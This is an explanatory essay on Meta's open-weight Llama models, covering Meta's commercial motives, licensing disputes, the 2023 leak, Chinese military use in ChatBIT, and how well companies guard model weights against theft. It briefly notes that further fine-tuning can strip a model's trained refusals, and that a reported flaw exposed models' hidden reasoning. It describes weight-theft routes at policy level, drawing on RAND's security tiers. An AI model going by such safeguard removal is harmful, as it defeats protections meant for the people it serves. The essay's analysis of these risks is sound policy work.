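# Meta's commercial stake in open weights and the Chinese military's use of Llama

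## Llama, open weights and the dispute over China

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its main versions between February 2023 and April 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to their best models without letting customers download them, while Meta eventually let almost anyone download Llama and run it for free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this was good for Meta and the United States, and that closing the models would not keep them from China because China could steal them. In November 2024 it emerged that researchers tied to China's armed forces had built on Llama. Meta kept its next main models, the Muse family, closed from April 2026, then began releasing some weights again that August.

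### What a company gives away with a model

Nearly everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its weights, so a "13B" model has 13 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights file and a fairly short program to run it has the model. They don't need the training data or the thousands of chips used in training, but they do need their own hardware. A small Llama runs on a good laptop, but the largest that Meta released in 2024 fills a server, and Meta conceded in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that the average developer would find it hard to use.

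Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through the developer's own products or through an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive answers. TIME reported in July 2024 that selling access this way lets a company protect its intellectual property, monitor how people use the model and bar those who abuse it. Meta advertised that developers could run Llama anywhere "without sharing data with Meta". A hospital or a bank will count that as a benefit, but it also means that Meta cannot see who is running a downloaded copy, or for what purpose.

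Whoever has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. In 2024, Meta showcased a version of Llama adapted to medicine, meant to help guide clinical decisions. An army can do the same with military documents. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A chat model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo that.

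Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, typically a small model on the outputs of a large one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited much of the quality of the company's new models to distillation from a far larger one that it had not released. Distillation doesn't require access to the larger model's weights, so a competitor can try to copy some of a closed model's capabilities through an API.

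A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. If OpenAI finds a fault in a closed model, it can correct the fault or switch the model off for every customer at once. Copies of an open-weight model are stored on disks that the developer does not know about. Their owners can pass them on, and the copies keep working even if the developer changes its mind. The developer can then rely only on the licence, the terms that a user accepts on downloading. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, Meta may end the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model, but Meta has to rely on the user to do so.

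### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta's first release was much more cautious than its later reputation suggests. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama) in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement, used the words "publicly releasing", but Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at less than a tenth of the size, and that Meta trained the whole series only on publicly available data.

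The restriction held for a week. On Friday, 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread by torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

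Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meanwhile, Meta was sending takedown requests, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub that treated a user's copy as an infringement of Meta's property. Meta had already sent the files to researchers outside the company, so the leak is weak evidence about how well a developer can guard weights it never shares. It is much better evidence that weights shared with a limited group will spread beyond it.

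Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June 2023, putting the word "leak" in quotation marks. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "within days of the announcement" and that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They found no sign of a meaningful risk assessment before the release. They also pointed out that while Meta spoke of a leak, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

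The senators worried, for example, that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son in need of money if a user asked for one, while ChatGPT would refuse. Their broader objection was that a company can adapt a centralised model when people abuse it, but criminals can keep using an open one indefinitely after its release. They acknowledged that open access helps outsiders find flaws and may stop a few large firms from dominating the field.

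The senators asked Meta to tell them by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model was too capable to make public. Their list of dangers included spam, fraud, malware and harassment, but not China or any foreign military. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to an open, science-based approach.

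Meta made its next release more open. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, it published Llama 2 and its weights, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. It argued that openness was safer because a large community of developers would find problems and help fix them. Users no longer needed approval as researchers. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, they gave Meta their contact details and accepted the licence.

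Llama 3 followed in April 2024. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first frontier-level open source model, meaning one at or near the best that existed. Meta had trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) with over 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which the US government had barred from sale to China. Anyone who downloaded the model got the product of that computing for free. Meta's claim to be near the frontier was fair at the time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and its page *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 it tracked at release and 169th of 248 now. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg also published the letter that made his case on China.

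Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. It held back the largest, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion, saying that it was still in training. Meta had used Behemoth as the teacher model for Scout and Maverick.

### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Meta has called Llama "open source" since Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative, the standards body that has maintained the term's definition for nearly three decades, says this is wrong. In ordinary software, open source means anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose, so a licence that discriminates against particular people or fields of work does not qualify.

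Llama 2's licence restricts both who may use the model and what they may use it for. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Meta kept that clause in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. The original terms also barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs, but Meta lifted the ban on using outputs in July 2024. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses including fraud, malware, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure, espionage, and "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications".

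In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", though it did not question Meta's wish to limit competitors' use of the model. It also thought some of the licence's bans unwise in themselves, since work on critical infrastructure or controlled substances can do a great deal of good. After Llama 3, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it accused Meta of "open washing" and objected that newer licences shut out people in the European Union.

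The other objection concerns training data. A programmer can rebuild and alter ordinary software from its source code, but someone who has only a model's weights can modify the model without being able to reconstruct how it was made. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI that requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. It does not require the data itself, and BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) expected that someone would eventually have to fill that gap. Llama does not meet even this weaker requirement. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta does not disclose the training data.

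The dispute over whether Llama is open source matters to its use by China's military, because a licence that met the Open Source Initiative's standard could not forbid military use by any country. The clause that lets Meta call such use unauthorised is one of those that disqualify Llama as open source. The label may also have legal consequences. Meyer noted that open-source encryption software can breach US export restrictions unless its publisher makes it available without limits on further distribution, and that Meta would hardly welcome the same logic for AI.

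"Open-weight" is the more accurate term, and Meta itself used it for Llama 4. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also used the term when it recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor such models without restricting them.

### The Chinese military and the question of harm

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces and answers to the Communist Party. Its leading research body is the Academy of Military Science (AMS), which works on doctrine, strategy and technology. Much of the research the PLA uses is done elsewhere. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, the Chinese government presses civilian universities and companies to share technology and expertise with the armed forces. A ban on military use is hard to apply in this system, because a university laboratory that downloads a model for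 civilian work may have military partners. Researchers from AMS and universities built ChatBIT, the military question-answering model that made news in November 2024, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

Critics of open release say it gives a rival state technology it would otherwise lack. Zuckerberg replies that China would get leading American models anyway, so closing them would mainly hurt American startups, universities and small businesses. Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". The disagreement is partly about facts: how well companies can protect weights, what Chinese developers could already build themselves, and what the PLA's researchers gained from Llama. It is also about Meta's credibility, because Meta had commercial reasons to give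 its models away, and a company in that position might have said the same about China whether or not the evidence supported it.

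## How giving models away served Meta's business

Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which contains his argument about Chinese espionage, also has a section on why free release was good for Meta. He had been giving investors much the same reasons for a year. Some are stronger than others, and some better explain why Meta built its own model than why it gave the model away.

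### Free models and paid advertising

In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models isn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama doesn't undercut the company's revenue as it would for a closed developer. This is true but incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on subscriptions and API fees, and they would lose customers to a free model as good as theirs. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024, around 98% of it from advertising, which giving Llama away doesn't reduce.

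Meta could even gain from making models cheap for everybody. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. Cheaper petrol makes people want more cars, so a carmaker would like petrol to be a commodity, sold in identical form by many sellers who can't charge much above cost. Joel Spolsky, a programmer with a widely read blog on the software business, argued in 2002 that smart companies deliberately create such markets for their products' complements, and the industry still calls the tactic "commoditising the complement". Google gives phone makers the Android operating system because cheap smartphones bring more people to its search advertising.

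Meta sells advertising and business messaging, and AI models are a complement to both, so Meta profits from cheap AI, whoever supplies it. Many businesses talk to their customers through Meta's messaging apps, which earns Meta money, but somebody has to type the replies. On Meta's July 2023 earnings call, Zuckerberg said the practice had taken off in some countries where labour is relatively cheap, naming Thailand and Vietnam. If a model can type the replies, the practice could spread to countries with higher wages. In an April 2024 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, he made a similar point about the 200 million or so creators on Meta's platforms, who don't have enough time to answer their followers.

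Free weights can also lower rivals' prices. Several cloud companies can host the same Llama model, so they have to compete on price. A closed developer then has to offer something better or charge less. According to the letter, running Llama 3.1 405B cost roughly half as much as running GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Prices for model access fell steeply in 2024, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to Llama, because chips and software were also improving and Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers were competing for the same customers.

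Open release helps Meta's business only while the model is an input to something else that Meta sells, as Zuckerberg recognised. He told Patel that the model might end up being "more of the product itself", and that open release would then be a trickier calculation because "you are commoditizing yourself then a lot." In April 2024 he didn't think Meta was in that position. When Patel asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

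### Apple and the fear of a gatekeeper

Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's and Google's operating systems. In the letter, Zuckerberg called building services within Apple's limits one of his formative experiences and complained about its fees, its arbitrary rules and the products it had blocked. He told Patel that the blocked products upset him more than the fees. He feared that a handful of companies with closed AI models would end up in Apple's position, "able to tell you what you can build".

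Meta had good reason to worry about depending on other companies. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. This made Meta's advertising harder to target, and Meta could do little about it. David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated in February 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year.

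This is a reason to build a model, but not to give it away. Google avoids depending on other companies' models by training its own leading models, which it keeps closed. Zuckerberg told Patel only that it was worth it for Meta "to go build a model ourselves". In the letter, he also gave a reason to share the model. If Meta were the only company using Llama, he argued, nobody else would write tools for it or tune chips to it, and Llama would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system that lost most of its market to the free Linux. He had made a milder version of this argument on Meta's February 2024 earnings call, saying that once other companies standardise on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily build their innovations into its own products.

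The business case for release depends on other companies adopting Llama and staying with it. On Meta's October 2024 earnings call, Zuckerberg said Llama was "quickly becoming a standard across the industry". A few weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported over 600 million downloads of Llama models. Downloads are a weak measure of lasting adoption, because one developer may download a model many times, automated systems do so even more often, and many people try a model once and drop it.

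The bigger problem is that any lead in adoption may not last, because developers can usually switch a program from Llama to a different model with modest changes. A company that leaves the iPhone, by contrast, loses all the users who own one. The original fear also looks somewhat overdone, because if developers can switch models easily, no single supplier has the hold over them that Apple has over Meta.

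### Cheaper computing

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more" on AI over time. If outside developers found ways to run the models 10% more efficiently, a figure he used hypothetically, Meta would save billions or tens of billions of dollars, which he said was "probably worth a lot by itself."

Some evidence supported this. On the July 2023 call he pointed to quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Developers normally keep a weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fills about 26 gigabytes. At four bits per weight it needs about 6.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. About a week after the leak of March 2023, a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published llama.cpp, a free program that used quantisation to run LLaMA on a MacBook. In a data centre, quantisation lets each chip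 hold more of a model and spend less time fetching weights from memory, though it usually reduces the quality of the output somewhat.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program closer to Meta's own needs. vLLM, described in a September 2023 paper, manages memory better when one model is serving many people at once. The researchers reported that it handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems on the same hardware. They tested it on LLaMA and OPT, an older model that Meta had also released.

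However, quantisation and vLLM work on any open-weight model, so Meta could have used both even if researchers had developed them on another company's model. There were few good alternatives in early 2023, so Meta's release probably made some of this work happen sooner. As other companies released more open-weight models, Meta had less need to release its own to benefit from this kind of research.

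Zuckerberg's precedents for Llama were the Open Compute Project and PyTorch. Facebook founded the Open Compute Project in 2011 and used it to publish the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers built their production around them, and prices fell as volume grew. Zuckerberg told Patel that this had "saved us billions of dollars". Meta's researchers released PyTorch, a software toolkit for building and training neural networks, in 2017. It became the usual choice in AI research, and outside programmers contribute corrections and new features that Meta can use directly.

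Neither precedent fits Llama very well. Open Compute saved money because larger manufacturing orders lower the cost of each unit, but copying a file of weights costs almost nothing however many companies do it. PyTorch improves when outside programmers fix a few lines of code and Meta merges their changes. But someone who fine-tunes Llama for medicine produces a new set of numbers, and Meta has no simple way to combine thousands of such sets into the next Llama. Meta does get useful methods, tools and papers from outside work on Llama, but once these are published, Google and OpenAI can use them too.

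### Recruiting

Zuckerberg said on the February 2024 call that openness "helps us recruit the best people at Meta". Researchers like to publish and to work on things that other people use. On the July 2023 call, he had also said that recruits would arrive already knowing Meta's tools. The argument is plausible, because Meta was competing with OpenAI and Google for a few thousand specialists and its public reputation had suffered badly in the years before.

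Meta's record of recruiting and keeping researchers is mixed. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first LLaMA paper, left in 2023 to help found Mistral, a French company that released its own open-weight models. By May 2025, 11 of the paper's 14 authors had left Meta, according to a count by Business Insider. A famous open model makes its authors famous too, which helps competitors find them. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so by then Meta was apparently not relying on its standing among researchers. None of this refutes Zuckerberg, since Meta might have lost more people, or lost them sooner, with a closed model.

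### The 700-million-user clause and the cloud companies

Companies above the 700-million-user limit had to ask Meta for a separate licence to use Llama. On the July 2023 call, Zuckerberg explained the clause as a way to charge the big cloud companies. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama, he said, "we should get some portion of the revenue". The following spring, he told Patel that Meta wasn't trying to stop such companies from using Llama and only wanted them to talk to it first.

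The clause is an odd way to achieve that purpose, because it counts users and ignores whether a company resells anything. It would have covered Snap, which is not a cloud provider but competes with Instagram for young users and advertisers, and which had reported 750 million monthly users a few months earlier. A small hosting company with a few thousand customers could sell access to Llama without reaching the limit. The investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, in *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, read the clause as keeping Meta's main competitors from using the model for free, which it also does. The threshold would also have covered Tencent and ByteDance, China's largest social media companies, but not a Chinese military institute, which has almost no monthly users. Meta dropped the restriction from its API terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026).

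Meta never presented the income from these deals as important. Zuckerberg said he didn't expect it to be large in the near term. A few minutes later, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told the same investors that she didn't expect Llama to produce a separate line of revenue. By April 2024 Meta had deals with what Zuckerberg called "basically all these major cloud companies", but he still didn't know how significant the money would be.

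More detail came out in a lawsuit that Richard Kadrey and other authors filed against Meta in 2023 for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. Meta's defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts are less likely to accept that defence when the copying is for profit, so each side had a reason to slant its account of Llama's earnings. Meta's brief said the company "hopes one day to recoup its significant investment". The plaintiffs' lawyers replied, in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), that Meta "is not a charity" and that Llama was a "calculated bet" on enormous profits.

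A filing by the authors suing Meta for copyright infringement revealed that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosting companies earn from Llama, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025). The percentage and the companies' names remain unknown. In his *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria let Meta keep its partners' names secret but made it disclose its spending and revenue estimates. *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, names Amazon's cloud service, Google Cloud and Nvidia as sharing revenue with Meta. The filing doesn't support that, and TechCrunch had listed them only as companies that host Llama.

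Meta forecast that generative AI would earn it $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025. Its estimates for the years up to 2035 ran from $460 billion to $1.4 trillion. Chhabria's June 2025 opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* gives the larger figures as a total over ten years, which is an average of $46 billion to $140 billion a year. *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, dates an estimate of more than $2 billion for 2025 to June 2024, the month before Zuckerberg's letter.

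The forecasts also seem to cover more than Llama. Chhabria wrote in one passage of the opinion that Meta expected Llama to generate these sums, but in another he attributed them to generative AI as a whole, which seems to be the right reading. TechCrunch's *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025) noted that the documents don't include Meta's definition of a generative AI product. Meta's assistant might one day carry advertisements or charge a subscription, and that income would be far larger than any share of revenue from a cloud company. The forecasts show that Meta expected to make a great deal of money from AI while giving the model away, but not that it expected the money to come from licensing the model.

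The sums for 2025 were equal to between 1% and 2% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. They would have covered the 2024 budget of its generative AI group, which TechCrunch put at over $900 million, but that budget excludes data centres, where most of the money goes. Chhabria concluded that Meta had developed Llama "for commercial reasons" but still ruled for Meta on fair use.

### Lighter rules in Europe

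In August 2024, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, argued in a joint article that simpler and more consistent European rules would help open-source AI grow. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, which is less strict with some open models than with closed ones. Zuckerberg had not included regulation among the reasons he gave investors that February.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption therefore saves some paperwork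 that a company of Meta's size could easily handle.

It also stops where the rules become expensive. Open release brings no such relief for a model with "systemic risk", whose developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15 trillion tokens, that gives

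6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵,

or more than three times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained on about as much text, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stays below it. So the exemption was open at most to Meta's smaller models, while the one with which it claimed to have reached the frontier was outside.

Even the smaller models may not qualify for the open-source exemption. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines saying that a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it has restrictions triggered by the number of users. The 700-million-user clause is a restriction of this kind. Meta apparently couldn't claim the exemption while keeping the right to charge the largest companies, and it kept the clause in its Llama licences.

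The timing also makes regulation a less likely motive for Meta's original decision to release its models openly. European negotiators agreed on the exemption in December 2023, five months after Meta released Llama 2. Meta didn't seem to feel welcome in Europe afterwards, either. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

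### When closing would pay better

Cheaper computing is the largest of these benefits that anyone has put a number on. As an illustration, suppose Meta spends $50 billion a year on AI and outside developers make all of it 10% cheaper, saving Meta $5 billion a year. That saving has to outweigh the profit Meta could have made by keeping the model closed and selling access through an API.

Closing the model pays better once the extra yearly sales exceed s × C / m, where C is the yearly spending, s is the share of it that openness saves, and m is the share of each extra dollar of sales left after the cost of serving customers. If openness saves 10% of $50 billion and the margin is 50%, the break-even point is 0.10 × $50 billion / 0.50, or $10 billion a year. Anything Meta could earn from an API or from cloud companies while keeping the model open doesn't count toward these extra sales.

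| Saving due to openness | Yearly saving | Break-even sales at a 50% margin | Break-even sales at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The top row uses a high estimate of Meta's savings. Much of the company's AI spending has nothing to do with Llama. Zuckerberg told Patel that many of Meta's chips were training the systems that choose what people see in Reels and the Facebook and Instagram feeds. Better ways of running a language model don't obviously help with that. Even without releasing Llama, Meta would have found some of the savings itself or taken them from work on other companies' open models. A saving of 2% seems easier to defend than 10%, though both are guesses.

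In 2024, giving Llama away made commercial sense even at the 2% saving in the bottom row. The New York Times reported that September that OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion for the year, of which $2.7 billion would come from ChatGPT. That left around $1 billion for everything else, including the API. To earn back that saving by selling Llama, Meta would have had to outsell the market leader as a new entrant without its own cloud business.

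The answer changes as the market grows. The low end of Meta's own long-range forecast averages $46 billion a year. If selling access to models brought in a quarter of that, the resulting $11.5 billion would exceed the break-even point in the top row at a 50% margin. Meta's spending would probably grow too, which would raise the break-even point. Even so, Meta could sensibly give its models away in 2024 and close them a few years later solely because its estimate of the market's size had risen.

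### Doubts about the return

Fortune wrote in November 2024 that Meta's strategy of giving Llama away "has perplexed many Meta watchers", since the company had spent billions on the models and expected capital spending of as much as $40 billion that year. Planned capital spending for 2025 started at $60 billion. Zuckerberg had said on the October 2024 call that openness was "good business" because it made Meta's products better than if the company were "on an island building a model" that nobody else was standardising around.

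The claim that openness improved Meta's products is harder to check than the claim that it made servers cheaper. Meta used Llama widely, including in its assistant, text tools for advertisers and Ray-Ban glasses, but it could have done the same with a closed model. Openness helped only to the extent that outsiders improved Llama. In February 2024, Zuckerberg said that lower computing costs would benefit "everyone including us", VentureBeat reported. That included Meta's competitors, who got the improvements without paying to train Llama.

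By the spring of 2025 there was also less sign that community help was keeping Meta near the front. When Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again that April, he put to him the impression that the gap between the best closed and the best open models had grown over the previous year. Llama 4 Maverick stood 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and models of its class from OpenAI and Google seemed to be beating it on major benchmarks. Zuckerberg replied that it had been a very good year for open source overall. That may have been so, but it was no answer about Llama: other companies' open models could flourish while Meta's fell behind. The same month Meta held its first conference for Llama developers and showed a preview of an API of its own, and Kalley Huang (2025) of The Information headed her report *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*

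Llama 4's weakness in 2025 doesn't prove that giving models away was a mistake, because the model might have been no better if Meta had kept it closed. But several of the gains, including outside tools, prestige with researchers and pressure on rivals' prices, depended on Llama being good enough for other people to want, and they would shrink as its lead shrank.

In the first interview, Zuckerberg told Patel that many investors could understand open release only as a phase before Meta made its models proprietary. He compared them to Romans before the emperor Augustus, who could think of peace only as the time between wars. Two years later, Meta kept the weights of its first Muse models closed.

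## The argument that Chinese theft makes secrecy pointless

Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter also answered people who wanted American companies to close their models so that China couldn't get them. TIME quoted his reply that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". His reasons take up only a few sentences, most of which appear in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024). Laid out step by step, they are:

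1. America's adversaries are "great at espionage".
2. A model's weights fit on a thumb drive, so stealing them is fairly easy.
3. Most technology companies are far from working in a way that would make such theft harder.
4. So if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would still have the leading ones.
5. Startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.
6. Restricting American developers to closed models would also raise the chance that the United States doesn't lead at all.
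7. Closing the models would therefore hurt America and its allies without stopping China.

The argument's weak point is its inference that China would have whatever it could steal. Zuckerberg gave no estimate of how likely a theft was or how long it would take.

He also compared open release with "a world of only closed models", which would come about only if every developer closed its models or governments forced them to. The argument therefore works better against a ban than as an explanation of Meta's own choice. A ban of some kind was possible at the time. TIME noted that two bills, California's SB 1047 and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would have limited what companies like Meta could release.

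Zuckerberg's alternative to closed models was an open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with the American government and its allies to secure a lasting "first-mover advantage". The source of that advantage isn't obvious, because everyone can download open weights on the same day. The United States would have to gain its lead from something else, such as better chips or early access for its own agencies.

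### Does a leading model fit on a thumb drive?

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on the day of the letter, which makes it a fair test. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

Shops already sold thumb drives that held a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, so the claim was literally true. Quantisation to four bits per weight cuts the file to about 203 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap thumb drive. Some newer models are much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Quartz (2026). It would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits. A thief might need a portable hard drive instead, which would still fit in a pocket.

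How hard the file is to steal depends little on whether it fits on a drive, though. An insider has to plug the drive into a machine that can read the whole file, and a company can keep its weights on guarded servers that most employees can't access. A hacker abroad has to send the file out over a network, where its size slows the theft. If the company limits outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte a second, sending 810 gigabytes takes more than nine days. At a tenth of that speed it takes about three months, which gives the company a long time to notice.

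RAND, an American policy research institute, made a similar point in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study based partly on interviews with 32 specialists. It expected the growing size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Some of the specialists thought limits on data traffic were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun restricting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

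### How well companies guard their weights

Zuckerberg had good reason to take Chinese espionage seriously. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he stole AI trade secrets and shared them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he had copied files for about a year. But the files concerned Google's chips and data centres, not model weights.

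There was also evidence of poor security. Less than three weeks before the letter, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and the company believed the person had no ties to a foreign government.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irretrievably. The certain case was Meta's own LLaMA. The other was a Mistral model, which an early customer's employee leaked in January 2024. Neither was a theft from a company that kept its weights private. The lack of a public example of such a theft is not very reassuring, because many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew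 of had never become public.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
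| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight control over who can use the weights, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers of security |

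These levels help separate what companies couldn't do about theft from what they hadn't done. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and would probably require help from national security agencies. If the Chinese government had made stealing one American model a top priority, no company could have counted on preventing the theft. Zuckerberg was right about that much, although the specialists disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers.

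Below that level, weak security was largely a choice. RAND's urgent recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside experts to attempt a theft. RAND judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority, and that none had yet done so fully. Zuckerberg described the industry's poor security as though nothing could be done about it, although he ran one of these companies and it was preparing to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

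More recent accounts suggest that companies still put speed first. *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, published by Transformer in August 2026, quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that keeping weights safe from nation states would take "extreme" measures, which he didn't think a company developing AI at high speed could adopt any time soon. Anthropic could presumably protect its weights better by developing models more slowly, but it was unwilling to do so while its competitors kept going. A single company may have little choice about this, but a government could change that by requiring the same precautions of every company.

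According to the same article, researchers found a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that let outsiders recover the full reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the companies had tried to encrypt. The companies first received a report of the flaw in May 2026, and Transformer reports that they had done nothing about it by August.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines another target for theft, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. A company can gather its weights on secure servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and it can leak in a conversation at a conference. It may also be more valuable than stolen weights in the long run, because a rival can use it in its next model, while a stolen model becomes outdated. Keeping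 weights closed does little to prevent such leaks, though publishing them makes the problem somewhat worse because weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

### Comparing theft with release

Even if China steals some closed models, it still matters how often and how soon it succeeds. Theft is uncertain and takes time, and at first only the thief has the model. Open release gives the weights to every Chinese company, university and military institute on the first day, with no risk of arrest or failure. The researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama didn't have to steal it.

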